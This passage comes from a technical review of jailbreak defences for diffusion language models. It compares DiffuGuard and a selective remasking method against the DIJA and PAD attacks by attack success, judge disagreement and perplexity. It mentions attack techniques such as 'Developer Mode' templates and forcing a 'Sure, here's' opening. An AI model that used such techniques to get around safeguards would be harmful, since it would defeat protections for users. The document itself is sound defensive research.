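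The main results use two judges. The HarmBench classifier checks the reply against the request to determine whether the model did what was asked. Llama Guard 3 checks the reply alone for unsafe content. GPT-2 Large computes perplexity over the pooled tokens of all replies, which limits the influence of a few garbled replies.

| Model and attack | Repair | ASR, HarmBench classifier | Unsafe, Llama Guard 3 | Perplexity |
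|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dream, DIJA | None | 82.0% | 80.7% | 11.4 |
| Dream, DIJA | Full | 33.3% | 84.0% | 537 |
| Dream, DIJA | Limited | 69.3% | 81.3% | 46.6 |
| Dream, PAD | None | 51.7% | 64.0% | 8.5 |
| Dream, PAD | Full | 12.0% | 70.0% | 687 |
| Dream, PAD | Limited | 49.0% | 63.3% | 8.8 |
| LLaDA, DIJA | None | 78.7% | 82.0% | 9.3 |
| LLaDA, DIJA | Full | 42.7% | 81.7% | 255 |
| LLaDA, DIJA | Limited | 70.7% | 83.7% | 41.8 |
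| LLaDA, PAD | None | 58.7% | 75.7% | 6.1 |
| LLaDA, PAD | Full | 34.3% | 73.7% | 231 |
| LLaDA, PAD | Limited | 57.3% | 74.7% | 6.2 |

According to the HarmBench classifier, full repair more than halved the ASR on Dream under both attacks. But perplexity rose 47-fold under DIJA and 80-fold under PAD. The model mostly replaced its harmful answers with broken text rather than stock refusals, which would have kept perplexity low.

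Limited repair looks far gentler, but it also did much less, partly because it often did not run. Yusuf and colleagues report the average number of passes through the model for each reply. DiffuGuard needs one pass for the audit and eight for a repair. Under PAD, the average was 116 passes without a defence and 125 with full repair, which implies that the repair ran on every reply. With limited repair it was 117 on both models, so the audit ran but almost never triggered a repair. Under DIJA, by the same calculation, limited repair appears to have run on 56% of the replies from Dream and 64% of those from LLaDA.

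The audit threshold is probably the cause. For limited repair it was 0.35 on LLaDA, 0.5 on Dream under DIJA and 0.75 on Dream under PAD, all well above the 0.1 that Li and colleagues used. Full repair used a different threshold, which Yusuf and colleagues do not state. The PAD figures for limited repair therefore reflect little more than the effect of DiffuGuard's noise, which was almost zero. The DIJA figures combine repaired replies with untouched ones. We cannot tell from either set of figures whether leaving the attacker's text intact makes a repair less destructive.

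### Why the judges disagree

Full repair did not improve Dream's safety as measured by Llama Guard 3. Under DIJA, the share of replies that Llama Guard 3 classified as unsafe rose slightly, from 80.7% to 84.0%, while the attack success rate (ASR) measured by the HarmBench classifier fell by 49 points on the same replies.

A possible reason is that the replies contain text the attacker wrote, which a judge may count against the model. To check this, Yusuf and colleagues cut out the attacker's text and judged only the words in the positions that had started as masks. They also added WildGuard, a third judge model. These are the harmful shares for Dream under DIJA:

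| Repair | HarmBench classifier | Llama Guard 3 | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.0% | 48.7% | 97.3% |
| Full | 22.0% | 44.7% | 98.3% |
| Limited | 54.3% | 55.7% | 98.0% |

The attacker's text clearly influenced Llama Guard 3. Without that text, the share of undefended Dream replies it labelled harmful fell from 80.7% to 48.7%. But the classifiers still disagreed about full repair, which lowered the harmful share by 54 percentage points under the HarmBench classifier and by four under Llama Guard 3, while WildGuard still labelled nearly every reply harmful.

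The judges are probably responding to different features of the text. Garbled text doesn't carry out a request, so the HarmBench classifier counts it as a failed attack. The other two judges may score it as harmful because it can still be full of dangerous words. If so, the repair destroyed the instructions but left much of the harmful vocabulary in place. The HarmBench figure would then be the better guide to what an attacker gains, since nobody can follow scrambled instructions. However, none of the three is fully convincing here, because judge models are trained mostly on fluent replies, and text with a perplexity of 537 is far from fluent.

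The choice of judge cannot fully explain the conflict with the original results, because Li and colleagues also found a large improvement when they used Llama Guard 3 to judge replies to PAD. The share judged harmful fell from 70.38% to 19.42% on Dream and from 86.54% to 17.12% on LLaDA. Those runs combined DiffuGuard with the self-reminder, which Yusuf and colleagues did not use. An instruction to refuse politely may give the model something coherent to write when it has to refill a whole reply. The human reviewers' results are consistent with this. The reviewers counted only attempts to refuse as safe, so their ASR of 30.5% for Dream with both defences implies that about 70% of the replies they read contained recognisable refusals. That would be unlikely if the text were as garbled as in the later test.

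### When the repair runs on ordinary prompts

XSTest is used here to show what the repair does when there is no attack. It has 250 safe questions and 200 unsafe ones that look similar, and Yusuf and colleagues gave the models all 450 without disguising them. The replies contain no attacker's text, so full and limited repair can change the same positions and differ only in the audit threshold.

They measured refusals in two ways. WildGuard judged the whole reply, and a simple text search looked for stock openings such as "I'm sorry". For the safe questions, the two methods gave very different results:

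| Model | Setting | Refusals, WildGuard | Refusals, stock openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dream | No defence | 55.5% | 44.9% |
| Dream | Full repair | 64.1% | 6.7% |
| Dream | Limited repair, threshold 0.5 | 54.6% | 41.9% |
| LLaDA | No defence | 20.7% | 9.7% |
| LLaDA | Full repair | 42.8% | 4.0% |
| LLaDA | Limited repair, threshold 0.35 | 24.4% | 10.7% |

Dream refuses about half of these harmless questions even without a defence. With the full-repair setting, WildGuard found more refusals on both models, while the text search found far fewer. This could happen if the repair garbled the replies. The text search would miss refusals that no longer begin with "I'm sorry", while WildGuard may count garbled replies as refusals because they don't answer the question.

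The WildGuard percentages exclude replies that WildGuard gave no valid label, most of which were probably blank. Undefended Dream had 121 of these among its 750 replies to safe questions. After full repair there were none, so the repair seems to have filled the blank replies with text. Lee and Han saw the reverse on AdvBench, where DiffuGuard emptied nearly every reply. The same defence can apparently fill or empty replies, depending on the set-up.

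The excluded replies differ between settings, so the fairest comparison uses only prompts and runs where both replies received a label. On those, full repair raised the refusal rate measured by WildGuard by 7.6 percentage points on Dream and 16.7 on LLaDA. WildGuard also labelled 14.3% of Dream's replies to safe questions as harmful, up from 2.2%.

The result for the unsafe questions is worse. With full repair, Dream's refusal rate fell from 99.5% to 75.8%, and the share of replies that WildGuard labelled harmful rose from zero to 23.2%. Stock refusals dropped from 98.8% to 13.5%. Some of the harmful labels may again be reactions to garbled text, but Dream clearly refused less often, which is the risk of auditing only the prompt.

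At the higher threshold of 0.5, Dream refused 99.2% of the unsafe questions, and WildGuard classified only 0.2% of the replies as harmful. The outcome therefore depends almost entirely on whether the audit fires on ordinary prompts. But Yusuf and colleagues calibrated these thresholds using the safe XSTest questions, so new harmless prompts might trigger more repairs.

### Why the reports of damage differ

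Li and colleagues reported no significant harm to DiffuGuard's ordinary performance. They based this on MMLU, GSM8K, the programming test HumanEval and their 500 harmless requests. The three teams used different settings:

| | Li and colleagues | Lee and Han | Yusuf and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply length in tokens | 128 | 128 | 128, or the length of the DIJA template |
| Denoising steps | 64 | 128 | 128 |
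| Sampling temperature | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Audit threshold | 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.35 to 0.75 for limited repair |
| Main judge | GPT-4o-mini | Llama Guard 4 | HarmBench classifier and Llama Guard 3 |

Block length may explain why the damage in the May test reached entire replies. Lee and Han generated each reply as a single block, so a repair of the first block could rewrite nearly all of it. If a reply had several blocks, the repair would not directly delete the later ones. This is an inference, since Lee and Han did not test shorter blocks. Block length also cannot explain the disagreement with Li and colleagues, who also used 128-token blocks for LLaDA.

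The audit threshold doesn't explain it in any simple way either. A threshold of 0.35 should trigger fewer repairs than one of 0.1, yet Lee and Han found more damage. The type of attack may matter more. The audit is designed to detect a separate template in front of the request, such as the "Developer Mode" passage, whereas PAP rewrites the request itself and leaves no template to detect. That would fit the jump in blank replies on AdvBench and the lack of one on JailbreakBench.

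Some of the agreement between the papers is also doubtful. Lee and Han's ASRs for DIJA on AdvBench match those of Li and colleagues to the second decimal on both models, with no defence, with DiffuGuard and with the self-reminder. Lee and Han used a different judge, temperature and number of steps, so six exact matches are very unlikely. Their threshold of 0.35 makes the matches even less likely, because DIJA had already succeeded far more often when Li and colleagues raised theirs from 0.1 to 0.3. Lee and Han probably copied these figures, in which case the figures do not confirm the original result.

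Lee and Han tested DiffuGuard against DIJA on JailbreakBench, for which Li and colleagues give no DIJA results. They found that DiffuGuard lowered the attack's success rate on LLaDA from 72% to 65% but raised it on Dream from 28% to 51%.

Even attacks with the same name can differ between papers. Li and colleagues found that PAD never succeeded against undefended Dream on HarmBench requests, as judged by the HarmBench classifier. Yusuf and colleagues used the same classifier, model and source of requests, and found a success rate of 51.7%.

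The reports most likely differ because the damage DiffuGuard does to replies depends mainly on how often its repair step runs. On GSM8K, the repair made no difference to the score, and DiffuGuard as a whole lowered it by one to three points. When repair was limited so that it almost never ran on replies to PAD, perplexity hardly changed. Where it ran on every reply, perplexity reached the hundreds. Raising the threshold for repair avoids most of the damage but also removes nearly all of the protection. At the thresholds that kept PAD replies fluent, the attack succeeded 49.0% of the time on Dream, compared with 51.7% without any defence.

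## Why does suppression leave replies empty or broken?

None of the teams that measured the damage isolated its cause. Li and colleagues switched DiffuGuard's repair on and off as a whole, so their results can't separate the effects of deleting words at random, barring them from their old positions and refilling the gaps in eight passes. Lee and Han blame the removal of tokens regardless of their role in the text, but they did not test that explanation. Indirect evidence, from the rules of the repair and experiments on ordinary text, suggests that random deletion does little harm to the writing by itself and that most of the broken text comes from the other two steps, though the blank replies are harder to explain.

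### Random deletion removes mostly harmless words

Suppose that a 32-token block contains 4 harmful tokens, and that a defence turns 16 of the 32 back into masks at random. On average, it removes 2 harmful tokens and 14 harmless ones. The probability that it removes all four harmful tokens is

$$
\frac{16}{32}\cdot\frac{15}{31}\cdot\frac{14}{30}\cdot\frac{13}{29}\approx 0.051 .
$$

| Harmful tokens removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
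|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless tokens removed | 16 | 15 | 14 | 13 | 12 |
| Probability | 5% | 25% | 40% | 25% | 5% |

Deleting more tokens helps only slowly. At DiffuGuard's rate of 90%, the defence would remove 29 of the 32 tokens. It would catch all four harmful ones 66% of the time, but would also delete about 25 of the 28 harmless ones. In a 128-token block with the same proportion of harmful tokens, removing 115 tokens would catch all 16 harmful ones only 16% of the time.

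The arithmetic is exact if tokens are chosen at random, but the share of harmful tokens is invented. Counting harmful tokens in a real reply may be impossible, because dangerous instructions can consist entirely of ordinary words.

Yao makes a similar point about errors in ordinary text. Let $N_c$ correct tokens each contribute $s_+ > 0$ to the quality of the context, and let $N_e$ wrong ones each contribute $s_- < 0$. If a sampler remasks every token with probability $\sigma$, and a mask contributes nothing, the expected quality is

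$$
Q_{\text{random}} = (1-\sigma)(N_c s_+ + N_e s_-).
$$

Useful and harmful context shrink in the same proportion. In the 32-token example, 2 of the 16 surviving tokens are harmful on average, the same one in eight as before.

Deleting a harmless word does no lasting damage if the model puts it back, however, and Yao's experiments show that random remasking can even help. These are results on GSM8K for LLaDA2.1-mini, the 16-billion-parameter model with built-in editing, which Yao switched off for this comparison:

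| Tokens remasked | Limit per position | Accuracy | Passes per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 86.58% | 0.28 |
| Random, 2% per step | 3 times | 87.11% | 0.43 |
| Random, 10% per step | 3 times | 89.76% | 1.35 |
| Random, 10% per step | 8 times | 91.28% | 2.88 |
| Probability below 0.7 | 3 times | 91.13% | 0.58 |

Random remasking needed about five times as many passes as targeted remasking to reach the same accuracy, but it did not break the answers. Random choice alone is therefore unlikely to explain a perplexity in the hundreds. DiffuGuard's deletion may still be part of the cause, because none of these runs removed close to 90% of a reply at once. DiffuGuard's repair also differs from Yao's runs in that the deleted words cannot return to their positions and the model has only eight passes to replace about 115 of them.

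### The right word cannot come back

The ban applies at every position that the repair remasks, whatever the word there was doing. Take the harmless reply "An adult has 206 bones." and suppose, for simplicity, that each word or number is one token. In this invented example, the repair removes four of the seven tokens:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | An | adult | has | 206 | bones | . | (end) |
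| After deletion | mask | adult | mask | mask | bones | . | mask |
| Barred | An | – | has | 206 | – | – | (end) |
| Possible refill | The | adult | had | 207 | bones | . | It |

Some words can be replaced with no loss, as "An" could have been with "Every". But "has" is the natural verb here, no other number is correct, and without the end token in position 7 the reply runs on into a new sentence.

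The ban costs most where the model was most certain. If the original word had probability $q$, all the other words together have $1-q$, so the best substitute cannot have more than that. If every position is like this and the context stays the same, then the perplexity of the new text, as measured by the same model, obeys

$$
\text{perplexity} \ge \frac{1}{1-q}.
$$

That gives at least 10 for $q = 0.9$ and at least 100 for $q = 0.99$. The bound is only a guide to the published figures, because neighbouring words change during a real repair and Yusuf and colleagues measured perplexity with a separate model, GPT-2 Large.

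Without a ban on restoring them, most deleted words return. In one of Yao's settings, which remasked every token whose probability had fallen below 0.9, 98.8% of the remasked positions got their old word back, even though these tokens were the most likely to be wrong. DiffuGuard's rule reduces that share to zero. After a 90% deletion, fewer words would return even without this rule, since little context remains to predict them from.

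The model's only way around the ban is to shift a phrase along by a token. For example, "Well, an adult has 206 bones" uses every banned word at a position where it is allowed. But the surviving tokens stay in place, so each shifted phrase has to fit exactly into the gap between them. With about 13 survivors in a 128-token block, these gaps average around eight tokens.

The ban is part of the published algorithm, but its effect on fluency is an inference, because Li and colleagues kept the ban in place while varying the noise, the audit threshold and the share of tokens removed.

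### Words chosen in the same pass can clash

In each repair pass, the model fills about 14 positions independently. *ReMaRL* (Shibaev, Biktimirov and colleagues, 2026) describes the typical result as predictions that are individually plausible but inconsistent together.

For example, suppose that two masked positions should hold the name of an American city, and that the model's probabilities are 0.40 for "Los Angeles", 0.35 for "New York" and 0.25 for "New Orleans". In the first position, "New" is the most likely token, with a total of 0.60. In the second, "Angeles" is the most likely, with 0.40. If the sampler commits both in one pass, the text reads "New Angeles", which was not one of the options. If it uses two passes and commits "New" first, the probability of "York" rises to 0.35/0.60, or 58%, and the text reads "New York".

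DiffuGuard's repair also takes the most likely permitted word at each position, so it can make this error too. The ban probably makes clashes more frequent. Moving a phrase along by one token works only if all of its words move together, but each word is chosen without regard to the others chosen in the same pass. One position may get the shifted word and its neighbour the unshifted one, which would leave a word doubled or missing.

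Ordinary generation got worse with fewer passes in two studies. In *NAVIRA*, Fomenko, Kryzhanovskiy and colleagues (2026) generated free text with a small masked diffusion model of 170 million parameters. Without any correction, perplexity rose from 67.0 with 1,024 passes to 72.2 with 256 and 89.6 with 64. Shibaev and colleagues trained small add-on networks to choose which positions LLaDA should fill, and for every network they tested, average accuracy on GSM8K and MATH-500 rose with the number of passes. With a network that could only fill masks, and eight passes for a 256-token answer, LLaDA solved 38.26% of the GSM8K problems. In Li and colleagues' tests, undefended LLaDA solved 74.68% with 64 passes for 128 tokens, though the set-ups differ in other ways.

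Rewriting in too few passes therefore reduces accuracy and fluency even when nothing else is wrong. But cutting the passes sixteenfold raised perplexity by only a third in the small model, whereas DiffuGuard's full repair raised Dream's perplexity 47-fold under DIJA. Unless quality drops sharply somewhere below 64 passes, the low number of passes cannot explain the whole increase. A test with more than eight repair passes would check this directly, but Li and colleagues report none.

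### Surviving words shape the rewrite

A masked diffusion model uses every visible token as evidence for the words around it. Yao demonstrated this with the sentence "I went to [X] and visited the [M] Tower", where [M] is a mask and Yao varied what filled [X]. A specific word at [X] sharply changed the model's predictions for [M], just as "Paris" would favour "Eiffel". When [X] was also a mask, the model lacked that clue.

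Harmful context works in the same way. Li and colleagues found that fixing the opening of LLaDA's replies to plainly harmful requests as "Sure, here's" raised the attack success rate by 76.9 percentage points. Lee and Han tracked tokens in LLaDA's replies to JailbreakBench requests, scoring each by how closely its internal state matched a direction associated with harm. Tokens that scored as risky when committed usually remained so as the text around them filled in. When a jailbreak succeeded, 80% of these tokens still scored as risky 32 steps later and 72% after 96 steps, compared with 64% and 60% when it failed.

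This influence is the best-measured of the possible causes, and it fits the steep fall in attack success when DiffuGuard's deletion rate rises from 75% to 95%. But those results concern harm, and Li and colleagues don't report perplexity for the different deletion rates, so we can only infer how surviving words might break a sentence. For example, if "stir", "minutes" and "cup" survive from a set of instructions and the model then begins to refuse, it has to build the refusal around those three fixed words. It might produce "I'm sorry but stir I can't minutes help with cup".

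Surviving harmful text seems to explain why harm persists after a repair better than it explains why grammar fails. Yusuf and colleagues' full repair could overwrite most of the attacker's fixed text as well as the model's own, so it left less harmful context than limited repair did, but its output had far higher perplexity. However, the two versions used different audit thresholds, which confounds the comparison.

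### Can end tokens account for the blank replies?

DiffuGuard's blank replies may occur because, with the likely words barred, an end token becomes the strongest candidate left for the first position. Instruction-tuned diffusion models are prone to ending too soon. In *Rainbow Padding*, Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2025) studied this fault, which they call end-token overflow, in LLaDA and Dream without any safety defence.

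They trace it to the padding of training replies with end tokens. A model learns to match the frequency of each token at each position, so on average

$$
p(\text{end token at position } i) \approx \text{share of training replies with an end token at } i .
$$

This share approaches 1 towards the end of the row, and so does LLaDA's confidence, even before it has generated any text. Each end token that the sampler commits there raises the probability of an end token at earlier positions, and Kim and colleagues found a sharp increase as far as ten tokens away. The end tokens can spread backwards until no room remains for an answer.

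Their remedy, Rainbow Padding, keeps a single end token to close the reply and fills the rest of the row with seven different padding tokens in a repeating cycle. No padding token is then likely enough to win early. They retrained both models briefly with this scheme and compared them in 1,024-token rows without blocks. MATH is the larger set of competition problems from which MATH-500 comes:

| Model and test | Accuracy before | Average reply before | Accuracy after | Average reply after |
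|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, MATH | 0.1% | 1.4 tokens | 21.9% | 253 tokens |
| LLaDA, GSM8K | 3.0% | 1.2 tokens | 72.7% | 123 tokens |
| Dream, MATH | 0.0% | 1.8 tokens | 32.4% | 984 tokens |
| Dream, GSM8K | 60.6% | 91.6 tokens | 77.3% | 120 tokens |

Before retraining, LLaDA's replies averaged little more than one token. Retraining did not work perfectly, since Dream's average of 984 tokens on MATH suggests that it often failed to stop. But both models improved, which is good evidence that padding was the cause.

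It is less clear whether overflow also emptied the replies in Lee and Han's test. Those replies were only 128 tokens long, and the examples Kim and colleagues print are complete at that length. When asked for a factorial function, LLaDA wrote working code in a 128-token row but only "Sure," in a 1,024-token one. These are single examples on coding and mathematics, so they don't show how often replies fail at each length. Dream's replies to harmful requests were often blank at 128 tokens even without a defence, so overflow is still possible in short rows.

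DiffuGuard's ban could also make overflow worse. If a reply consisted of a 30-token refusal followed by 98 end tokens, a 90% deletion would leave about 3 words and 10 end tokens in place. At the 27 deleted word positions, the ban blocks the original word but allows the end token. At the 88 deleted end positions, it blocks the end token but allows words. This pushes end tokens towards the front of the reply and words towards the back, where the user never sees them, which would explain how the repair could erase a harmless refusal.

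The same rule should have the opposite effect on replies that were already blank. Their first token is an end token, which the repair would remask and bar 90% of the time. Of the 142 replies that undefended Dream left blank on AdvBench, about 128 should therefore have begun with a different token after repair. Yet Lee and Han counted 519 blank replies out of 520. Perhaps the replacement was another invisible token, such as a line break, or their code exempted end tokens from the ban. Yusuf and colleagues' results fit the published rule better, because full repair eliminated all the probably blank replies to safe questions.

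The drawback of barring end tokens is that the model may keep writing after it has answered the question. When Kim and colleagues lowered LLaDA's confidence in end tokens, as the developers of LLaDA 1.5 had done, the model answered a question about vectors, then generated a new problem, solved it and repeated it until the row was full. DiffuGuard's repair may do something similar to short replies by forcing words into space that should stay empty, which would add to the broken text and the high perplexity.

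Early termination is a measured fault of these models, but the idea that it contributes to DiffuGuard's blank replies is a guess, and the evidence for it is mixed. Testing it by running DiffuGuard on a model retrained with Rainbow Padding would take little compute, since the retraining took Kim and colleagues about six hours on two GPUs. If the blank replies disappeared, end tokens would be the likely cause.

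### How remasking for quality avoids the damage

Yao's method, token-to-mask refinement, also deletes committed words, but differs from DiffuGuard's repair in almost every other respect:

| | Token-to-mask refinement | DiffuGuard's repair |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens removed | Those with a probability below 0.7 | Random |
| Most removed at once | Half of the tokens open to revision | 90% of the block |
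| Original word | Can return | Barred from its position |
| Time for the rewrite | Ordinary denoising steps | Eight extra passes |

The probability test exempts the prompt and the tokens that the model has just filled. Unlike direct overwriting, it can remove a token without having a better candidate. In one of Yao's examples, the model had filled in "eat" medicine instead of "take" medicine. The built-in editor replaces a word only when a different one has the highest probability, so it kept "eat", at 0.41, over "take", at 0.25. The 0.7 rule removes "eat" so that the model can fill the position again later, when the surrounding text may be clearer.

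Yao's cap of three attempts per position prevents endless rewriting, but a stricter cap lowers accuracy. With only one attempt, the gain over built-in editing on GSM8K fell from about 1.6 points to 0.23. Some words apparently return before their neighbours have settled, so they need another attempt.

Waiting to refill masked tokens may also help. Yao used the same test to find suspect tokens and compared three ways of replacing them. Overwriting them immediately solved 89.39% of the problems, masking and immediately refilling them solved 89.99%, and masking them and refilling in later steps solved 91.13%. This order is consistent with both the mask and the delay contributing, but neither difference between adjacent results is statistically significant.

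Even this careful method damages some good answers. On GSM8K it corrected 56 answers that built-in editing had got wrong, but spoiled 35 that the editing had got right. The benefit also seems to depend on training. On Dream, which never learned to correct committed tokens, accuracy fell from 79.53% to 79.23%, and on the base version of LLaDA it hardly changed, from 73.31% to 73.39%. Remasking therefore made little difference to accuracy in the two model families that most safety papers use, which is further evidence that returning tokens to the mask is not what breaks a reply.

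Fomenko and colleagues address a different weakness, which is that a bad token can influence its own replacement. They started from PRISM, which adds a small trained component to score the quality of every token. PRISM finds bad tokens and predicts the words for the next step in a single pass, so the bad tokens are still in the input when the model makes those predictions. Their method, NAVIRA, uses two passes. The first scores the tokens so that the bad ones can be masked, and the second predicts new words from the masked text.

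The main version of NAVIRA also selects tokens partly by chance, because always taking the lowest scores led PRISM to remove the same positions repeatedly, including rare words that were correct. A token with score $s_i$ has the selection probability

$$
\pi_i = \frac{\exp(-s_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(-s_j/\tau)},
$$

where the temperature $\tau$ sets the amount of chance and rises during generation. The table compares the methods at equal numbers of passes. Entropy measures the variety of the vocabulary, and a low value means repetitive text:

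| Method | Perplexity, 128 passes | Entropy, 128 passes | Perplexity, 1,024 passes | Entropy, 1,024 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 76.30 | 5.66 | 67.01 | 5.62 |
| Fully random remasking (ReMDM) | 16.69 | 1.80 | 24.44 | 1.68 |
| PRISM | 25.75 | 5.17 | 7.59 | 4.75 |
| NAVIRA, lowest scores | 12.22 | 4.93 | 1.94 | 2.91 |
| NAVIRA, partly random | 19.34 | 5.20 | 2.69 | 3.30 |

At 128 passes, separating the two jobs halved PRISM's perplexity with little loss of variety. At 1,024 passes, the version that always removed the lowest scores reached a perplexity of 1.94, but this was low because the text was repetitive. A judge model gave that text an average of 2.77 out of 10, compared with 3.13 for PRISM's. The experiments used only the 170-million-parameter model and text generated without a prompt, so the results may not carry over to LLaDA or Dream.

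Fully random remasking also failed here, but it made the text repetitive, with low perplexity, whereas DiffuGuard's full repair produced text with very high perplexity. NAVIRA's two-pass design would not help DiffuGuard much, because DiffuGuard's repair already masks the selected words before the model predicts new ones. As in the comparison with Yao's method, the remaining differences are which words the repair selects, whether those words can return, and how much time the model has to replace them.

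## Can a defence remask only the tokens that carry the harm?

In the first version of their paper, from May 2026, Lee and Han proposed a defence that scores every token of a reply for harmfulness and remasks only those above a threshold. In their own tests, it stopped nearly all attacks on Dream but cut the model's correct answers on MATH-500 by two thirds. Yusuf and colleagues later ran an adapted version on models without instruction training. It made the output safer in three of four tests, but also far less fluent in the same three.

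### Scoring each token

At every position, each layer of the network holds an internal state that depends on the token there and on the text around it. Lee and Han looked for a direction among these states that separates harmful text from safe text. They collected 5,763 prompts with harmful replies and set against them refusals from a pool of 20 paraphrases. If $\bar h_{\text{harm}}$ is the average state over the harmful replies and $\bar h_{\text{safe}}$ the average over the refusals, the safety direction is

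$$
\hat v = \frac{\bar h_{\text{harm}} - \bar h_{\text{safe}}}{\lVert \bar h_{\text{harm}} - \bar h_{\text{safe}} \rVert}, \qquad s_j = h_j \cdot \hat v .
$$

The score $s_j$ measures how far the state $h_j$ at position $j$ lies along that direction, and a high score suggests harm. Suppose each state had only two numbers, and the average state was (4, 1) for harmful replies and (1, 5) for refusals. The difference is (3, −4), which has length 5, so the direction is (0.6, −0.8). A token with state (5, 0) then scores 3.

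The defence uses the direction twice. During an early part of the denoising, it steers the model by shrinking this component of the states at the prompt and at the masked positions:

$$
h_j \leftarrow h_j - \beta\, s_j\, \hat v .
$$

With $\beta = 0.5$, the state (5, 0) moves to (4.1, 1.2) and its score falls from 3 to 1.5. The formula applies whether or not the request is harmful, so it also shifts the states for a mathematics question. It moves states with a negative score, such as the refusal average at −3.4, towards the harmful side.

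After the steering phase, the defence remasks each position $j$ whose score $s_j$ exceeds a threshold $\theta$. The model fills the masked positions, and the defence scores the reply again. This repeats until no score exceeds $\theta$ or a fixed number of rounds has passed.

As an example, take a model that has to review a mystery novel without giving away the ending. The scores are invented, and the threshold is 1:

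| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | The | novel | is | slow | but | the | gardener | did | it |
| Score | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | **1.8** | **1.2** | **1.1** |
| After round 1 | The | novel | is | slow | but | the | killer | surprised | me |
| Score | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | **1.3** | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| After round 2 | The | novel | is | slow | but | the | ending | surprised | me |
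| Score | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The first six words survive, whereas deleting 90% of the words at random would have removed about eight of the nine. The second round is a false positive, because "the killer surprised me" reveals nothing, but it does no damage here.

The safety direction may be too broad. Each of the 20 refusals serves as the contrast for about 288 harmful replies on average. The refusals are stock apologies, which differ from those replies in style and length as well as in harm. A worked solution to a mathematics problem doesn't look like an apology either, so it might also score highly on this direction. Comparing the scores of harmless and harmful answers would show whether this happens.

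### Results on Dream and LLaDA

On AdvBench, Dream's average attack success rate (ASR) fell from 34.19% to 0.64% with the selective defence. Almost all of that fall came from the DIJA attack, whose ASR dropped from 99.23% to 0.19%, or one reply out of 520.

The 99.23% is one of the figures Lee and Han probably copied from Li and colleagues. When Lee and Han tested DIJA themselves on JailbreakBench, it succeeded against undefended Dream only 28% of the time. Its success rate without the defence may therefore have been well below 99% on AdvBench, and the improvement may be smaller than it looks.

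Lee and Han also don't report an empty rate or broken-sentence rate for this method, although they used both to criticise DiffuGuard. Without them, we can't tell from an ASR below 1% whether users would see refusals, blank replies or broken text.

Selecting which tokens to remask did not reliably protect harmless answers. On MATH-500, Dream's accuracy fell from 30.2% to 9.8% under selective remasking. That left 49 correct answers, more than the 22 under DiffuGuard and the 38 with the self-reminder. The test set-up may again account for some of the loss. LLaDA gained less safety than Dream, and its scores on the MMLU subset and TruthfulQA fell further than they had under DiffuGuard.

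Lee and Han's ablation on 50 prompts suggests why deletion alone is not enough. The attack success rate was 66% with remasking but no steering, and 56% with steering but no remasking. A model usually restores a word it has lost, so something has to change the rewrite, and in this defence the steering does that. But the difference between the two results is only five replies, 33 against 28, and could easily be chance.

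### The re-test on base models

In October 2026, Yusuf and colleagues tested their adaptation of the method on the base versions of LLaDA and Dream, which continue a text instead of answering a user. They took 600 unsafe prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text openings, and 600 from BeaverTails, a set of questions whose answers carry safety labels. For each prompt, the models generated 32 tokens in 32 steps. They used Llama Guard 3 to judge the results and GPT-2 Large to measure the perplexity of those results and of continuations of 600 harmless openings.

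| Model and unsafe prompts | Defence | Unsafe | Perplexity, unsafe prompts | Perplexity, harmless prompts | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, RealToxicityPrompts | None | 38.6% | 21.1 | 17.5 | 32 |
| | Selective | 22.4% | 225 | 21.6 | 62 |
| LLaDA, BeaverTails | None | 38.6% | 20.6 | 17.5 | 32 |
| | Selective | 15.6% | 487 | 943 | 55 |
| Dream, RealToxicityPrompts | None | 46.8% | 18.3 | 15.5 | 32 |
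| | Selective | 32.9% | 1,180 | 3,400 | 60 |
| Dream, BeaverTails | None | 38.7% | 12.7 | 15.5 | 32 |
| | Selective | 38.6% | 17.8 | 27.2 | 56 |

The first pair of rows shows the result one would want from a selective defence, at least on harmless text, where perplexity rose only from 17.5 to 21.6. The unsafe share fell by 16 points. The damage was confined to the unsafe prompts, where the model wrote broken text instead of toxic text.

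With the BeaverTails settings, the damage spread to harmless text as well, and perplexity reached 943. The harmless prompts were the same, so the difference must come from the settings, which used a direction built from other examples and a different layer of the network. The intervention was also shorter, at 8 steps instead of 16, so a longer intervention cannot explain the damage. The choice of layer also made a large difference on Duo, a small uniform-state model, where the adapted method lowered the unsafe share from 51.3% to 35.1% at layer 9 but only to 50.6% at layer 12.

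This test may make the method look worse than it would in use, for two reasons. Yusuf and colleagues chose the settings with the lowest share of unsafe outputs and measured quality on harmless text only afterwards, so a gentler setting might have kept more fluency. They also tested base models, which have little training in refusing and so may produce incoherent text once steering pushes them away from the harmful continuation.

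Even so, a much simpler approach did better for LLaDA on RealToxicityPrompts. It generated eight continuations and kept the one that a safety model rated best. Of the kept continuations, 19.0% were unsafe, and perplexity was 20.5. This took 256 passes, about four times as many as selective remasking.

### The re-test on instruction-tuned models

The results were much better on instruction-tuned models under attack. This table compares the adapted method with DiffuGuard's full repair on the same 100 HarmBench requests. Each cell gives the ASR from the HarmBench classifier, followed by the perplexity:

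| Model and attack | No defence | Selective | DiffuGuard, full repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, DIJA | 78.7%, 9.3 | 48.7%, 36.1 | 42.7%, 255 |
| LLaDA, PAD | 58.7%, 6.1 | 30.3%, 19.7 | 34.3%, 231 |
| Dream, DIJA | 82.0%, 11.4 | 68.0%, 45.9 | 33.3%, 537 |
| Dream, PAD | 51.7%, 8.5 | 33.3%, 23.7 | 12.0%, 687 |

On LLaDA, the selective method was about as safe as DiffuGuard, and its text had a small fraction of the perplexity. On Dream, it stopped far fewer attacks than DiffuGuard, but DiffuGuard's text was close to unreadable.

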